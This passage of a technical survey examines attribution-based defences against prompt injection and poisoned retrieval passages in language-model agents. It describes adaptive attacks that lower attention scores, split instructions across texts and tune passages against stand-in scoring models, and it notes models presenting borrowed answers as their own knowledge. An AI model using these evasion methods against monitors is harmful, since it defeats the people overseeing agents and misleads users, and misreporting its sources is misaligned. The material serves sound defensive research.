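Deleting a web page also deletes facts that the agent may legitimately need. AttriGuard, by He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keeps the facts and tries to take away the power to command. It runs the agent a second time on a weakened version of the outside text and blocks any action that the second run doesn't reproduce:

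1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, after reading the original text.
2. A language model rewrites the outside text. It turns structured data, which can resemble commands to software, into plain sentences, and it changes direct address into reports. "You should send the report", for example, becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. A stronger setting also tones down reasons that make an action seem necessary.
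3. The agent decides again from the rewritten text. Its earlier actions stay the same in both runs, so that small differences in planning don't accumulate.
4. If the second run proposes the same action with the same details, the action goes ahead. If only the details differ, another language model judges whether the action still fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't use that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the action.

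In the email example, the rewriting keeps the fact that the bridge opened in 1934, so the agent still writes to the colleague. It turns the order to send files into a report that the page contains such an order, so the agent should have no reason to follow it.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed attacks to 0% with each of four models. He and colleagues report an average loss of around 3% in completed tasks, although Llama-3.3-70B lost about 20 points on long travel-planning tasks, where its two runs often differed for harmless reasons. The defence roughly tripled the running time, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama. CaMeL, a system that plans its actions before it reads any outside text, also stopped every attack, but with Gemini it completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, while AttriGuard completed 67%.

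With GPT-4.1-mini, the mildest rewriting, which only flattens structured data, let 12.2% of one type of attack through. Adding the change of address reduced this to zero. When the agent acted directly on the rewritten text, without a first run on the original, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.6%. So it makes sense to use the rewritten text for checking and the original for the task.

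He and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew how the defence worked, saw which actions it blocked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attack succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, even though AttriGuard ran at its strongest setting. Against PromptArmor, which asks a language model to delete injected instructions, it succeeded in 29.5% of cases with Gemini and 41.0% with Llama. AttriGuard did much better, but its Gemini result is based on only four successes in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%.

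AttriGuard doesn't cover the original bridge question because it excludes attacks that change only what a model writes, as well as tasks in which the user hands a decision over to the outside text. A passage that states a false year in plain, impersonal prose would pass through the rewriting unchanged, and the second run would repeat "1961".

### Asking the model what it used

Every removal requires another run. Asking the model which passages it relied on would avoid those runs, but a planted passage can influence the model's citations in the same way as it influences the answer. In the TracLLM tests, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 50 retrieved passages and the wrong answer and asked it to cite the answer's sources. In ordinary attacks on Natural Questions, it named planted passages with a precision of 0.88, almost equal to TracLLM's 0.89. Precision fell to 0.50 when the planted passages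 also included a request not to be cited.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (October 2026) tested such reports in *Did the Model Use That?* by removing information and checking whether the answer changed. They gave a model a question along with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, then asked the question four more times without that information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer at first but repeated it in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the answer appeared in at least three reruns, or if the model hadn't given it in the first place. They left out cases where the answer appeared in exactly two reruns.

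They scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential pieces that a model credits and the share of non-influential pieces that it doesn't. A model that always credits, never credits or guesses scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 when the information was a user's suggestion. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

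Training made models much better at stating what their answers relied on. Zhou and colleagues took responses from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, corrected only the line that stated what the answer relied on, and trained the models on the results. The corrections came from the removal test, so the method needed no human labels. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, higher than any of the frontier models. Training a model only to admit the influence in its reasoning didn't improve the statement that the user saw. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the statement.

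Some of this ability carried over to other material. With longer passages that argued for a false answer, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the training run. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, the trained models scored only 0.75 to 0.79. Across several types of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong in about one in six cases. In most of the omissions the researchers examined, it presented an answer taken from the information as its own knowledge.

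A trained model can report its sources in the same run as its answer, which takes far less computation than removing each passage. But none of these tests included text written to make the model deny the text's influence, and such text misled GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information when the stakes are high.

Their labels also depend on removing one piece at a time. In their tests with several pieces, the pieces always disagreed, so the tests didn't cover redundant pieces. If two passages both gave the year as 1961, removing either one wouldn't change the answer, and the test would label both as not influential. A model trained on such labels would learn to report that it had relied on neither.

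## Whether an attacker who targets the score can hide the passage

Most of the defences described so far faced attackers who wanted a wrong answer and ignored how their passage would score. An attacker who considers the score needs a passage that still makes the model answer "1961" but either attracts little attention or can be removed with little effect. Two research groups have searched for such passages, each against an attention-based tool it had built. The first group's tool found the planted text after every successful attack, but up to 35% of the second group's attacks got past its filter.

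### The search against AttnTrace

Wang and colleagues took 50 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved ten genuine passages for each and added one planted text at the end, where it was most likely to work. The planted text was a prompt injection that openly told the model to give a particular wrong answer. A search program with full access to the model then looked for a short string to add before or after the instruction. AttnTrace had to select one text as the suspect. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers and supplied the attention weights. AttnTrace used weights from only one layer so that the attacker had fewer to lower.

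| What the search aimed for | Attack success, string before | Attack success, string after | Precision and recall on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 90% | 80% | 1.0 |
| The wrong answer | 100% | 98% | 1.0 |
| Low attention | 28% | 62% | 1.0 |
| Both | 94% | 98% | 1.0 |

Removing the suspected text always reduced the attack success rate to 2%, the same as without an attack. The third row supports the claim that the attacker's two aims, causing the wrong answer and keeping attention low, conflict, because searching for low attention alone made the attack much weaker. When the search pursued both aims, the attack stayed strong but the planted text was still conspicuous. On the scale that Wang and colleagues use, it was hard to get the planted text's attention below 0.3 without losing the wrong answer, while genuine texts were typically below 0.1.

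The experiment's design limits how far this result generalizes. The search could only add text around a fixed instruction, so the words most likely to draw attention stayed in place. A passage that states a false date in ordinary prose has no such fixed part. The search also tried to lower the average attention over all the planted tokens, whereas AttnTrace ranks texts by their five most-attended tokens, so lowering the average wouldn't necessarily lower the score that decided the ranking. The sample is also small. In the "both" row with the string in front, AttnTrace traced all 47 successful attacks, which is compatible with a true escape rate as high as 7 or 8%.

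### The search against the variance filter

Choudhary and colleagues used two existing search methods to alter passages with false content. They aimed to keep the model giving the wrong answer while evening out its attention across passages. The attacker knew the question, the model and every genuine passage in the context. The tests used 20 questions from each of three sets, and the table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer despite the filter.

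| Model and search method | News, multiple choice | News, no options | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, first method | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama 2, second method | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, first method | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, second method | 20% | 15% | 25% |

The twelve success rates average 22%. The highest, 35%, represents seven successes out of 20 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. The highest of twelve noisy figures also tends to be an overestimate, so the average is the better guide.

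On the full question sets, the ordinary false-content attack got past the same filter about 7% of the time with these two models. Part of the rise from 7% to 22% probably comes from the choice of questions rather than the search, because the 20 questions weren't a random sample. Choudhary and colleagues favoured questions on which existing attacks had already worked without the filter. The same problem affects their remark that an undefended system still does worse. Without the filter, the ordinary attack succeeded on 19% of the full sets, slightly less than 22%, but it would presumably have done much better on the selected questions. Settling this would require running the ordinary and adapted attacks on the same 20 questions, with and without the filter.

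The success rates also leave out some of the damage, because they count only the cases where the model gives the attacker's answer. Under the adaptive attacks, the models answered correctly only 35% of the time on average, and in another 43% of cases they gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. An attacker who only wants to keep people from learning that the bridge opened in 1934 succeeds whenever the model fails to give that date, even if it doesn't say 1961. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, since both models get only about 60% of Natural Questions right without an attack.

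The search took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours per question, roughly a thousand times as long as an ordinary attack. Choudhary and colleagues therefore describe these attacks as an extreme limit and not a practical threat. The search is too slow for attacking thousands of questions, but someone with a strong interest in a single answer could run one graphics processor for five hours. For someone who plants a web page, having to know the other nine passages seems a more serious obstacle, because search results change. The tests don't show whether an optimised passage still works after one of the other passages changes or the user rewords the question.

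### How both results can be true

Wang and colleagues looked only at attacks that had changed the answer and checked whether the planted text ranked first. Choudhary and colleagues looked at all attempts and checked whether the attacker's answer survived the filter, but a passage that gets past the filter can still rank first.

Take the bridge example, where the planted passage had 28% of the attention and the filter dropped it. Suppose the attacker rewrites the passage and brings its share down to 22%, leaving the nine genuine passages with about 8.7% each. The variance is then

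$$\frac{(22-10)^2 + 9\,(8.67-10)^2}{10} \approx \frac{144 + 16}{10} = 16,$$

which is below the threshold of 26.2. The filter keeps all ten passages and the model answers "1961". If a user later complains, a tracer that ranks the passages by the same shares will name the planted one at once, because it still has two and a half times as much attention as any other.

Any planted passage that gets between 10% and about 25% of the attention falls into this gap when the genuine passages share the rest equally. To escape a tracer as well, the attacker would have to make a much larger change, pushing the passage below at least one genuine passage, or below five if the tracer names five suspects.

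The overseer can narrow the gap by lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 10, the filter would react to any share above 19.5% and catch the rewritten passage, but it would also raise more false alarms. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests on clean sets, lowering the threshold from 26.2 to 10 raised the share of sets that lost at least one genuine passage from 24% to 33%. They didn't run the adaptive attacks against the lower threshold, and an attacker who knew about it could aim for a lower share.

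One attacker could only add text around a fixed instruction, while the other could alter a false statement, which probably leaves more room to hide. The attack on AttnTrace could search for up to 10,000 steps and the attack on the filter for only 100, but the methods differ, so the steps aren't directly comparable. Neither group tried its attack on the other's tool, so it's unknown how AttnTrace would rank the passages that got past the filter.

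### What a failed search leaves open

A search that finds a hidden passage proves that one exists, but a failed search shows only that one method didn't find one in the time it had. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{51}$ possible strings of just ten tokens. A search that tried a thousand strings at each of 10,000 steps would test only ten million of them. Good search methods don't pick strings blindly, and most strings are useless to an attacker anyway, but a better method could still find a passage that the failed search missed.

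Stronger adaptive attacks have got past other kinds of defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Kim and colleagues cite, reports this for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Researchers who build a defence know its weak points better than outsiders do, but they have less reason to keep attacking it once it has held. Their tests can still find weaknesses. The filter's own developers reported attacks that beat it, and their figures are a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve in that setting. AttnTrace's perfect score doesn't set an upper limit, because a stronger attack might still reduce it.

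Choudhary and colleagues consider the conflict between effect and stealth fundamental, but they add that an influence can be present without being practical to detect. They regard it as an open question whether someone could build an attack whose trace exists but takes an infeasible amount of computation to find.

### Adaptive tests of the other tools

The tests of other tools differ mostly in what the attacker was able to adapt to.

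| Tool | What the attacker adapted to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | The planted text's average attention | Planted text first in every successful attack |
| Variance filter | The variance of the attention shares | 10% to 35% of attacks succeeded |
| AttriGuard | Which actions the defence blocked | 6.6% and 9.8% of cases, on two models |
| RAGOrigin | The tool itself, in three attacks | Reported as robust |
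| CausalArmor | The conversation, but not the score | 3.7% of attacks succeeded |

The attacker in AttriGuard's test could adapt to the real defence over many attempts, which is closer to how a patient attacker would work than a single search against a formula. The result shows that running the agent a second time can fail as a defence, although it held in most cases.

Zhang and colleagues report that RAGOrigin withstood three attacks they had designed to bypass it. They argue that an attacker would have to beat all three of its scores at once. The similarity score is hard to lower, because the retriever only picks passages that resemble the question. The single-passage score is easier to escape if a passage produces the answer only in combination with others.

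The results for CausalArmor don't really show whether an attacker who targets the score can hide the passage, because the attackers in both tests adapt to the agent and not to the score. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kim and colleagues added two new injection wordings, which Gemini-3-Pro generated based on where the standard wording had failed. The DoomArena attacker can overwrite or delete the product data that the agent needs.

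An attack can also be optimised without being adaptive in this sense. Neural Exec, one of the injection methods that Wang and colleagues tested, uses text that a search has tuned to make models obey. Attention Tracker caught all of these injections but missed most of the simplest ones. Optimising for obedience alone seems to make an injection easier to detect, which fits the finding of Hung and colleagues that more successful attacks draw more attention away from the user's instruction. AttnTrace was tested on a health records agent whose memory contained planted texts with optimised triggers, and it found 94% to 100% of them across five ways of optimising the trigger. Neither result shows what would happen if the search were also designed to lower the score.

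Some tools give the attacker another opening because they read the planted text. RAGForensics, an earlier tracing tool, uses a language model to judge which passages are planted. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on an attack called Phantom, it missed 79% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. They attribute this to instructions inside the passages that misled the judging model. RAGOrigin, which scores passages using probabilities and similarity instead of a model's verdict, missed almost none.

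### Influence spread over several texts

An attacker can also split an instruction into segments rather than make one passage less conspicuous. Wang and colleagues split each of 100 instructions into four segments and inserted them at random places in long documents. No segment could produce the attacker's output without the others. They generated answers with GPT-4o-mini, then used the attribution tools to search for the segments. The table gives the tools' precision and recall.

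| Tool | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.37 |
| RAGForensics | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.13 |

The two weaker tools fail because they evaluate each text separately. AttnTrace flagged five texts in this test. When it flagged ten, its recall rose to 0.98, 0.88 and 0.98, but more than half of the flagged texts were not the attacker's. In a milder test with only two texts working together, it found 98% of planted instructions and 99% of planted false content.

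Wang and colleagues attribute this to each output token combining information from the whole context, which lets attention pick up the segments' joint influence. That can't be the full explanation, because AttnTrace computes its scores on random subsets with 40% of the texts. All four segments end up in the same subset with a probability of about $0.4^4 \approx 0.026$, so on average fewer than one of the 30 subsets it draws contains them all. In nearly all subsets, the instruction was therefore incomplete and could not have worked. The segments must have drawn attention anyway, presumably because the model was shown the finished answer and the segments shared words or ideas with it. This helps in tracing this kind of attack, but it also suggests that the score partly measures resemblance to the answer, which an attacker might be able to reduce.

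Wang and colleagues point out a weakness in their own test. Current models resisted the split instructions quite well, so the researchers removed the user's instruction to let the attack succeed, which left the segments with no competing task. The segments also weren't written with attribution scores in mind.

CausalArmor is more vulnerable in principle because it removes one piece of text at a time. Kim and colleagues argue that it is hard to spread an instruction's effect evenly across natural language text, because the effect tends to concentrate in one place. They report that the tool withstood attacks spread over several turns in AgentDojo. Their argument is plausible for an instruction cut into parts, because removing any necessary part stops the attack and gives that part a high score. It doesn't cover complete copies of an instruction, which an attacker can add without dividing the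 text carefully. Group-based scores, which Kim and colleagues suggest for future research, would catch those too.

### When most of the passages are planted

The variance filter assumes that most of the passages are genuine, and tuning cannot remove that limit. If six of the ten bridge passages say 1961 and receive 14% of the attention each, the four genuine ones get 4% each. The variance is 24, still under the threshold, so the filter keeps all ten. Even with a more sensitive filter, 1934 would look like the outlier because most of the passages say 1961.

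Choudhary and colleagues point out that an equal split between true and false passages can't be resolved without outside information. The filter's performance declines well before that point. When four of ten passages were planted, false-content attacks on multiple-choice news questions succeeded 33% of the time with the filter in place, averaged over the models they tested.

A tracer can avoid the problem by examining passages outside the context. In the main tests by Zhang and colleagues, the system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker planted five, so planted text could fill the entire context. RAGOrigin still found nearly all of it. It takes further batches from the collection, which give it genuine passages for comparison. It can use them because a user has already reported that the answer is wrong, which is outside information that a filter lacks.

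### Scores from a stand-in model

An attacker who wants to hide from a score also has to know which model computes it. For closed models, the overseer has to compute attention scores with a stand-in model, which seems to work surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to score the answers of six closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and found 87% to 92% of planted instructions and 93% to 100% of planted false passages. For Llama's own answers, the figures were 93% and 97%, respectively. On Natural Questions, removing the flagged passages cut the success rate of false-content attacks on GPT-5 from 42% to 4%, the same rate as without an attack.

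The filter also worked almost as well when a different model scored the passages. When Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B to score passages for GPT-4o, the average attack success rate fell from 24% to 7%. When Mistral-7B filtered passages for itself, the rate fell from 24% to 6%. Filtering with Mistral-7B lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on unattacked questions by about 6 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues tested the widest range of stand-ins. They tried seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and RAGOrigin's accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% for all nine attacks on Natural Questions. The smallest model is a poor imitation of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers. If it works just as well, the score can't depend much on imitating the answering model closely. The score more likely reflects a match between passage, question and answer that almost any language model can detect.

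This is a strength for finding planted passages but a reason to doubt the method's explanation of the answer. Suppose GPT-5 had learned in training that the bridge opened in 1961 and ignored the passages. Llama, shown the answer "1961" next to a passage containing "1961", would probably still attend to that passage. The overseer would rightly remove a false passage but would be wrong about what caused the answer. The stand-in can also make the opposite mistake, giving a low score to a passage that changed the answer, if the larger model works out an implication that the smaller one misses.

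CausalArmor depends more on its stand-in, because it must estimate how an agent's decision would change if a text were removed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which leave-one-out scores correlated at 0.94 between models that differed tenfold in size. In their own tests, though, CausalArmor stopped fewer attacks with smaller stand-ins. For Gemini-3-Pro, Gemma models balanced speed and security better than models from other families, perhaps because Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

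A stand-in may improve security if attackers don't know which model it is. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the stand-in can refine an attack against it offline, so they advise operators to keep its identity secret or change it regularly. An attacker would then need a passage that scores as unimportant on several candidate models at once. The protection is probably modest, because the number of suitable open models is limited and Ivankay and colleagues found that edits made to disturb one text classifier's explanations also disturbed those of others. Operators would also have to recheck thresholds and error rates for every new stand-in.

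A deeper problem with stand-ins is that the attacker's two aims may no longer conflict. Within a single model, it is hard for a passage to influence the answer and also look unimportant, but with a stand-in it has to influence one model and look unimportant to another. The attacker may not need to optimise for influence at all, since plain false statements already mislead strong models fairly often. To make the passage look unimportant, the attacker can download and study the stand-in, which is an open model. How much room this leaves depends on how differently the two models process the same text. The good results above suggest that they process ordinary planted passages much alike, but all of those results come from attacks that weren't trying to exploit the difference. In both searches against attention scores, the same model answered and supplied the scores.

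### The models these tests cover

The searches for hidden passages used Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. AttriGuard's adaptive test covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. The non-adaptive tests used somewhat stronger models, up to GPT-5 for AttnTrace and Gemini-3-Pro for CausalArmor. None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026.

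Newer models may be harder to mislead, which would help the defender regardless of the scores. But in ordinary tests by Choudhary and colleagues, the filter worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Injections succeeded on 33% of Natural Questions without the filter and on 19% to 29% with it, depending on how many tokens the filter counted. On Llama 2, the filter cut the rate from 73% to between 4% and 9%. Choudhary and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that DeepSeek-R1's final answer draws more on its own reasoning than on the passages, which would weaken its direct attention to the planted text. If so, a planted passage could be harder to find with the many current models that reason at length before they answer, even when the attacker has made no effort to hide it.

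## Whether a high score shows that a passage did wrong

An overseer who blocks whatever scores high needs more than a score that attackers can't fool. Outside text can influence an answer or an action for good reasons or bad ones, and even a perfectly faithful score measures only how strong the influence was. Ahad and colleagues develop this objection in their August 2026 audit of guardrails for software agents, starting from the transfer to Alice. Their argument has three steps:

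1. An agent often needs outside text to carry out what the user authorised, as when it has to look up Alice's account number. A faithful score will then show that the tool's output strongly influenced the transfer.
2. If an injection in the tool's output redirects the money to someone called Mallory, the output again has a strong influence, but the transfer is now unauthorised.
3. A strong influence therefore doesn't show whether the user authorised the action.

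The defender could still use a well-chosen threshold to separate unauthorised actions from authorised ones, but only if the unauthorised ones depend more strongly on outside text.

The problem arises in ordinary work. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 sensitive decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. When the user had supplied the value that the agent needed, the user's request was the dominant influence in 75% of cases. When the agent had to look the value up, this fell to 17%. The sample is small, but the paper on Agent-Sentry, another defence, reports the same pattern in agents that look up much of what they need.

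### The same transfer with one value moved

Real tasks differ in many ways at once, so Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases. Six involve sending money, and the others involve sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event or adding a user on Slack. Within each case, the permission, the action and its effect stay fixed, and only the source of one value, such as Alice's account number, changes. It comes from either the user or a legitimate tool. For comparison, the researchers also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as a transfer to Mallory.

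Ahad and colleagues used CausalArmor's score, which is the influence of the user's request minus that of the untrusted text, so a lower score looks more like an attack. CausalArmor's code wasn't available, so they rebuilt the score from the published formula and computed it with two models.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift when only the source changes | −1.18 | −1.01 |
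| Cases that shift towards the attack region | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average score of unauthorised actions relative to authorised ones | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases where the unauthorised action looks more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases where the harmless change shifts the score further | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The score worked as a measure of influence. When the value moved to the tool, the request's influence fell and the tool's rose in every case, and the value accounted for at least 96% of the shift. The score also contains some information about authorisation, since unauthorised actions scored as more suspicious on average. But the harmless change of source shifted the score about twice as far as a real change of authorisation did.

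Ahad and colleagues then tried every threshold that could make a difference, and none separated the authorised actions from the unauthorised ones well in these cases. Avoiding all false alarms would mean missing 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. A threshold of zero, CausalArmor's default, flags 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 92% with Gemma, but it also flags 62.5% and 73% of the authorised ones.

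The researchers chose cases in which the source would be easy to move, and these don't show how often real agents run into the problem. They also wrote the unauthorised actions themselves instead of waiting for an agent to propose them. A false alarm does less harm in CausalArmor than these figures suggest, because the system rewrites the flagged text and lets the agent decide again. In the reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered a rewrite, and each rewrite took about 2.4 seconds. A score that is a poor guide to authorisation may still be good enough for deciding when to take a quick precaution.

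### From influence to a block

AttriGuard blocks an action if a second run, using a weakened version of the outside text, doesn't support that action. It doesn't use a score. Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on the same 24 cases, with 240 runs for each type of action.

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Second run proposed the same call, so it went ahead | 70 of 240 (29.2%) | 138 of 240 (57.5%) |
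| Call went to a language model for review | 169 of 240 (70.4%) | 101 of 240 (42.1%) |
| Blocked after review | 112 of 169 (66.3%) | 86 of 101 (85.1%) |
| Blocked overall | 113 of 240 (47.1%) | 87 of 240 (36.3%) |

AttriGuard blocked authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones, although the difference could be due to chance. The review rejected a larger share of the unauthorised actions that reached it, as it should, but more than half of the unauthorised actions never did. If 169 of them had reached the review and it had rejected them at the same rate, AttriGuard would have blocked about 60%. The data don't show why the second run proposed the unauthorised call so often.

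A block doesn't determine the outcome, because the agent continues afterwards. Ahad and colleagues therefore also ran complete agents on 14 ordinary tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks on unauthorised actions, but after none of the nine blocks on authorised actions.

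The researchers predicted that AttriGuard would reduce users' authorised outcomes more when outside text conflicted with the request than when it agreed. The opposite happened. With conflicting text, authorised outcomes rose from 38 to 47 of 70 runs, which could be chance. They fell from 60 to 52 with text that agreed with the user, and from 41 to 35 with neutral text. On these tasks, the false alarms mostly hurt users who were not under attack. The conflicting text was the same instruction every time, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who adapt.

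### The only passage with the right answer

The same problem arises in question answering, even though it has no permissions to check. Suppose nobody has attacked the bridge question, and only one of the ten passages gives the opening year, 1934. The other nine cover the tolls, the engineer and other topics. The model answers "1934", and the passage with the year gets 28% of the attention while the others get 8% each. These are the same shares that made the variance filter drop the planted passage, so the filter would drop the only evidence for the correct answer.

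Removal scores can't distinguish an attack from an honest answer found in only one source either, since the model's answer depends on a single passage in both cases. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found that most successful attacks in its experiments still worked with a single planted passage, so a typical attack has one dominant passage.

Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer, which rules out cases where only one does. The filter's false alarm rate depends heavily on the questions. With Mistral-7B and Llama 2, it removed at least one passage from 9% to 11% of clean sets for multiple-choice news questions, about a quarter for news questions without answer options, and 36% for Natural Questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell by only 4 or 5 points, so other passages probably supported the same answers as most of the removed ones.

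The losses were sometimes much larger when the passages came from Wikipedia. When the filter counted only the five most-attended tokens in each passage, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 51% to 40% on multi-step questions, where a fact often appears in only one passage. Counting all tokens avoided these losses but stopped far fewer injections.

A genuine correction is the hardest case. If nine pages repeat an old mistake about the bridge and one reports what the archives show, the accurate page is the outlier. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, note that some attacks present their false claim as a correction or an update, so the wording may not distinguish a genuine correction from an attack either.

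Treating agreement between passages as a warning sign can lead a filter to remove genuine passages along with planted ones. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a filter that groups similar passages and removes groups that look coordinated. In one example, it removed five planted passages, and the model found the correct answer in the single passage that supported it. In another, five planted passages named Montgomery County and four genuine ones named Lehigh County. The filter removed all nine and kept only an irrelevant passage. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, so an accuracy test would count this as a success even though the user had lost every source for the answer.

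Many evaluations can't reveal such errors. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences against planted passages and found that 12 report no false alarm rate at the threshold they use. Choudhary and colleagues do report one. Test data can also hide false alarms. In RAGOrigin's evaluation, all 500 planted texts that Kumar and Sahaym checked contained the target question word for word, while none of the 9,500 genuine ones did. But a genuine page of frequently asked questions might well include "When did the Ellerby Bridge open?" above the answer. Such a page could look suspicious because two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure how closely a passage relates to the question, and the evaluation included no pages of this kind.

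### Inspecting before blocking

Defenders can reply that the score need only pick out a few passages, and a second check can then determine whether their content is true, where they come from or whether the user permitted the action. Tracing already relies on a separate judgment, because Wang and colleagues assume that someone has established that the output is bad before AttnTrace looks for its source. Even then, a high rank does not prove that a text is malicious. AttnTrace returns a fixed number of texts, so if it returns five when an attacker has planted three, at least two are not the attacker's.

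Wang and colleagues also tested whether AttnTrace could help detect attacks when it isn't known in advance whether one has occurred. DataSentinel, a language model trained to recognise prompt injections, flagged every clean document in their long-document test. Given only the three texts that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of clean documents, but it missed between 10% and 21% of successful attacks for five of the six types of injection, and none for the sixth.

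That is a large improvement, but the system can miss an attack at either stage. If the shortlist includes the planted text with probability $r$ and the check then recognises it with probability $d$, the system catches a share $rd$ of attacks. With $r = 0.95$ and $d = 0.85$, that is about 81%. The check can't recover a text that the shortlist left out, so an attacker can evade both stages by keeping the planted text's score low.

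A false alarm rate of 6% also means that most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an injection and the system catches 80% of them. In 100,000 documents, it would raise 80 correct alarms and about 6,000 false ones, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. That may be acceptable if flagged documents are only checked again, but not if the system deletes them.

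### AgentWatcher

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, was designed around a second check. It finds the three stretches of outside text, each about 210 tokens long, that get the most attention from an agent's proposed action. A second language model, the monitor, then reads them together with the user's task, the action and a list of rules. Under one rule, instructions the agent needs for the task don't count as injections.

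On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. The researchers also attacked the monitor itself, using text written to mislead it and an automated search. These attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time, compared with up to 60% without AgentWatcher. Each check takes about eight seconds, so the researchers recommend checking only risky actions.

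Attribution contributed less to these results than the design suggests. A monitor that read all the outside text did about as well on AgentDojo. The shortlist helped on a code-completion test, reducing the success rate of direct injections from 10% to 3%. But a poor shortlist can make the monitor less effective. When the researchers built the shortlist by averaging attention over fixed segments, direct injections in government reports succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 6% when the monitor read everything. The researchers blame the fixed segments, which can cut an instruction in two.

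The second check did less well in the audit by Ahad and colleagues. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. This was far better than any threshold on the influence score, which supports the defenders' reply. But when the outside text conflicted with the request, AgentWatcher flagged all 24 actions of each kind.

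The monitor's instructions probably explain this. They require it to report any injection it finds, even if the agent ignored the injection and did the task correctly. This is reasonable for an attack detector, but a report doesn't show whether the user authorised the action. An attacker could exploit the reporting rule to stop an agent from working without getting the agent to obey the injection.

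In a separate comparison on 200 inputs, switching AgentWatcher on reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 60% to 28%. This doesn't contradict the developers' figure of 71%, which comes from inputs without attacks, because these 200 inputs seem to have contained attacks. The software's response to an alarm probably added to the drop in completed tasks. It cancelled the proposed action and deleted the earlier tool results, which may have included facts the agent still needed.

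Some cases are hard to judge from the text alone. In one of the developers' own tests, the user had asked the agent to buy a pencil set, and the monitor flagged a harmless email. In the email, an acquaintance asked for a replacement light bulb and included a password so that the user could pay from the acquaintance's account. Wang and colleagues concede that such a request can be inherently difficult to tell from an attack without knowing how far to trust the source.

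### Judging a claim instead of an instruction

DataSentinel and AgentWatcher both look for instructions, so they offer little protection against a passage that only makes a false claim, such as that the bridge opened in 1961. A check for false content has to judge the claim itself. One approach is to look for contradictions between passages and keep the largest group that agrees. When Kumar and Sahaym ran such a filter on four collections, it rejected 42% of genuine passages. It would also reject a genuine correction if most passages repeated the old mistake.

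*Cordon-MAS* (2026) proposes a more careful check. One model turns each passage into short factual claims with their sources attached, which removes persuasive wording. A second compares the claims across sources, and a third classifies the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. The model that writes the answer never receives the original passages. If one passage gave 1961 and four gave 1934, the system could at least report a conflict. If only one passage gives a year, the system has nothing in the context to compare it with, whether the year is right or wrong, and needs evidence from outside the retrieved passages, such as the bridge authority's records.

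## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

An experiment can only cover attacks that someone has tried. A proof could also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so several groups have tried to prove something about attribution or about the systems that use it. Their results concern three different promises:

- A score is **stable** if small changes to the input can't change it much.
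- A score is **faithful** if it matches the real effect of a passage on the answer.
- An answer is **safe** if an attacker can't choose it.

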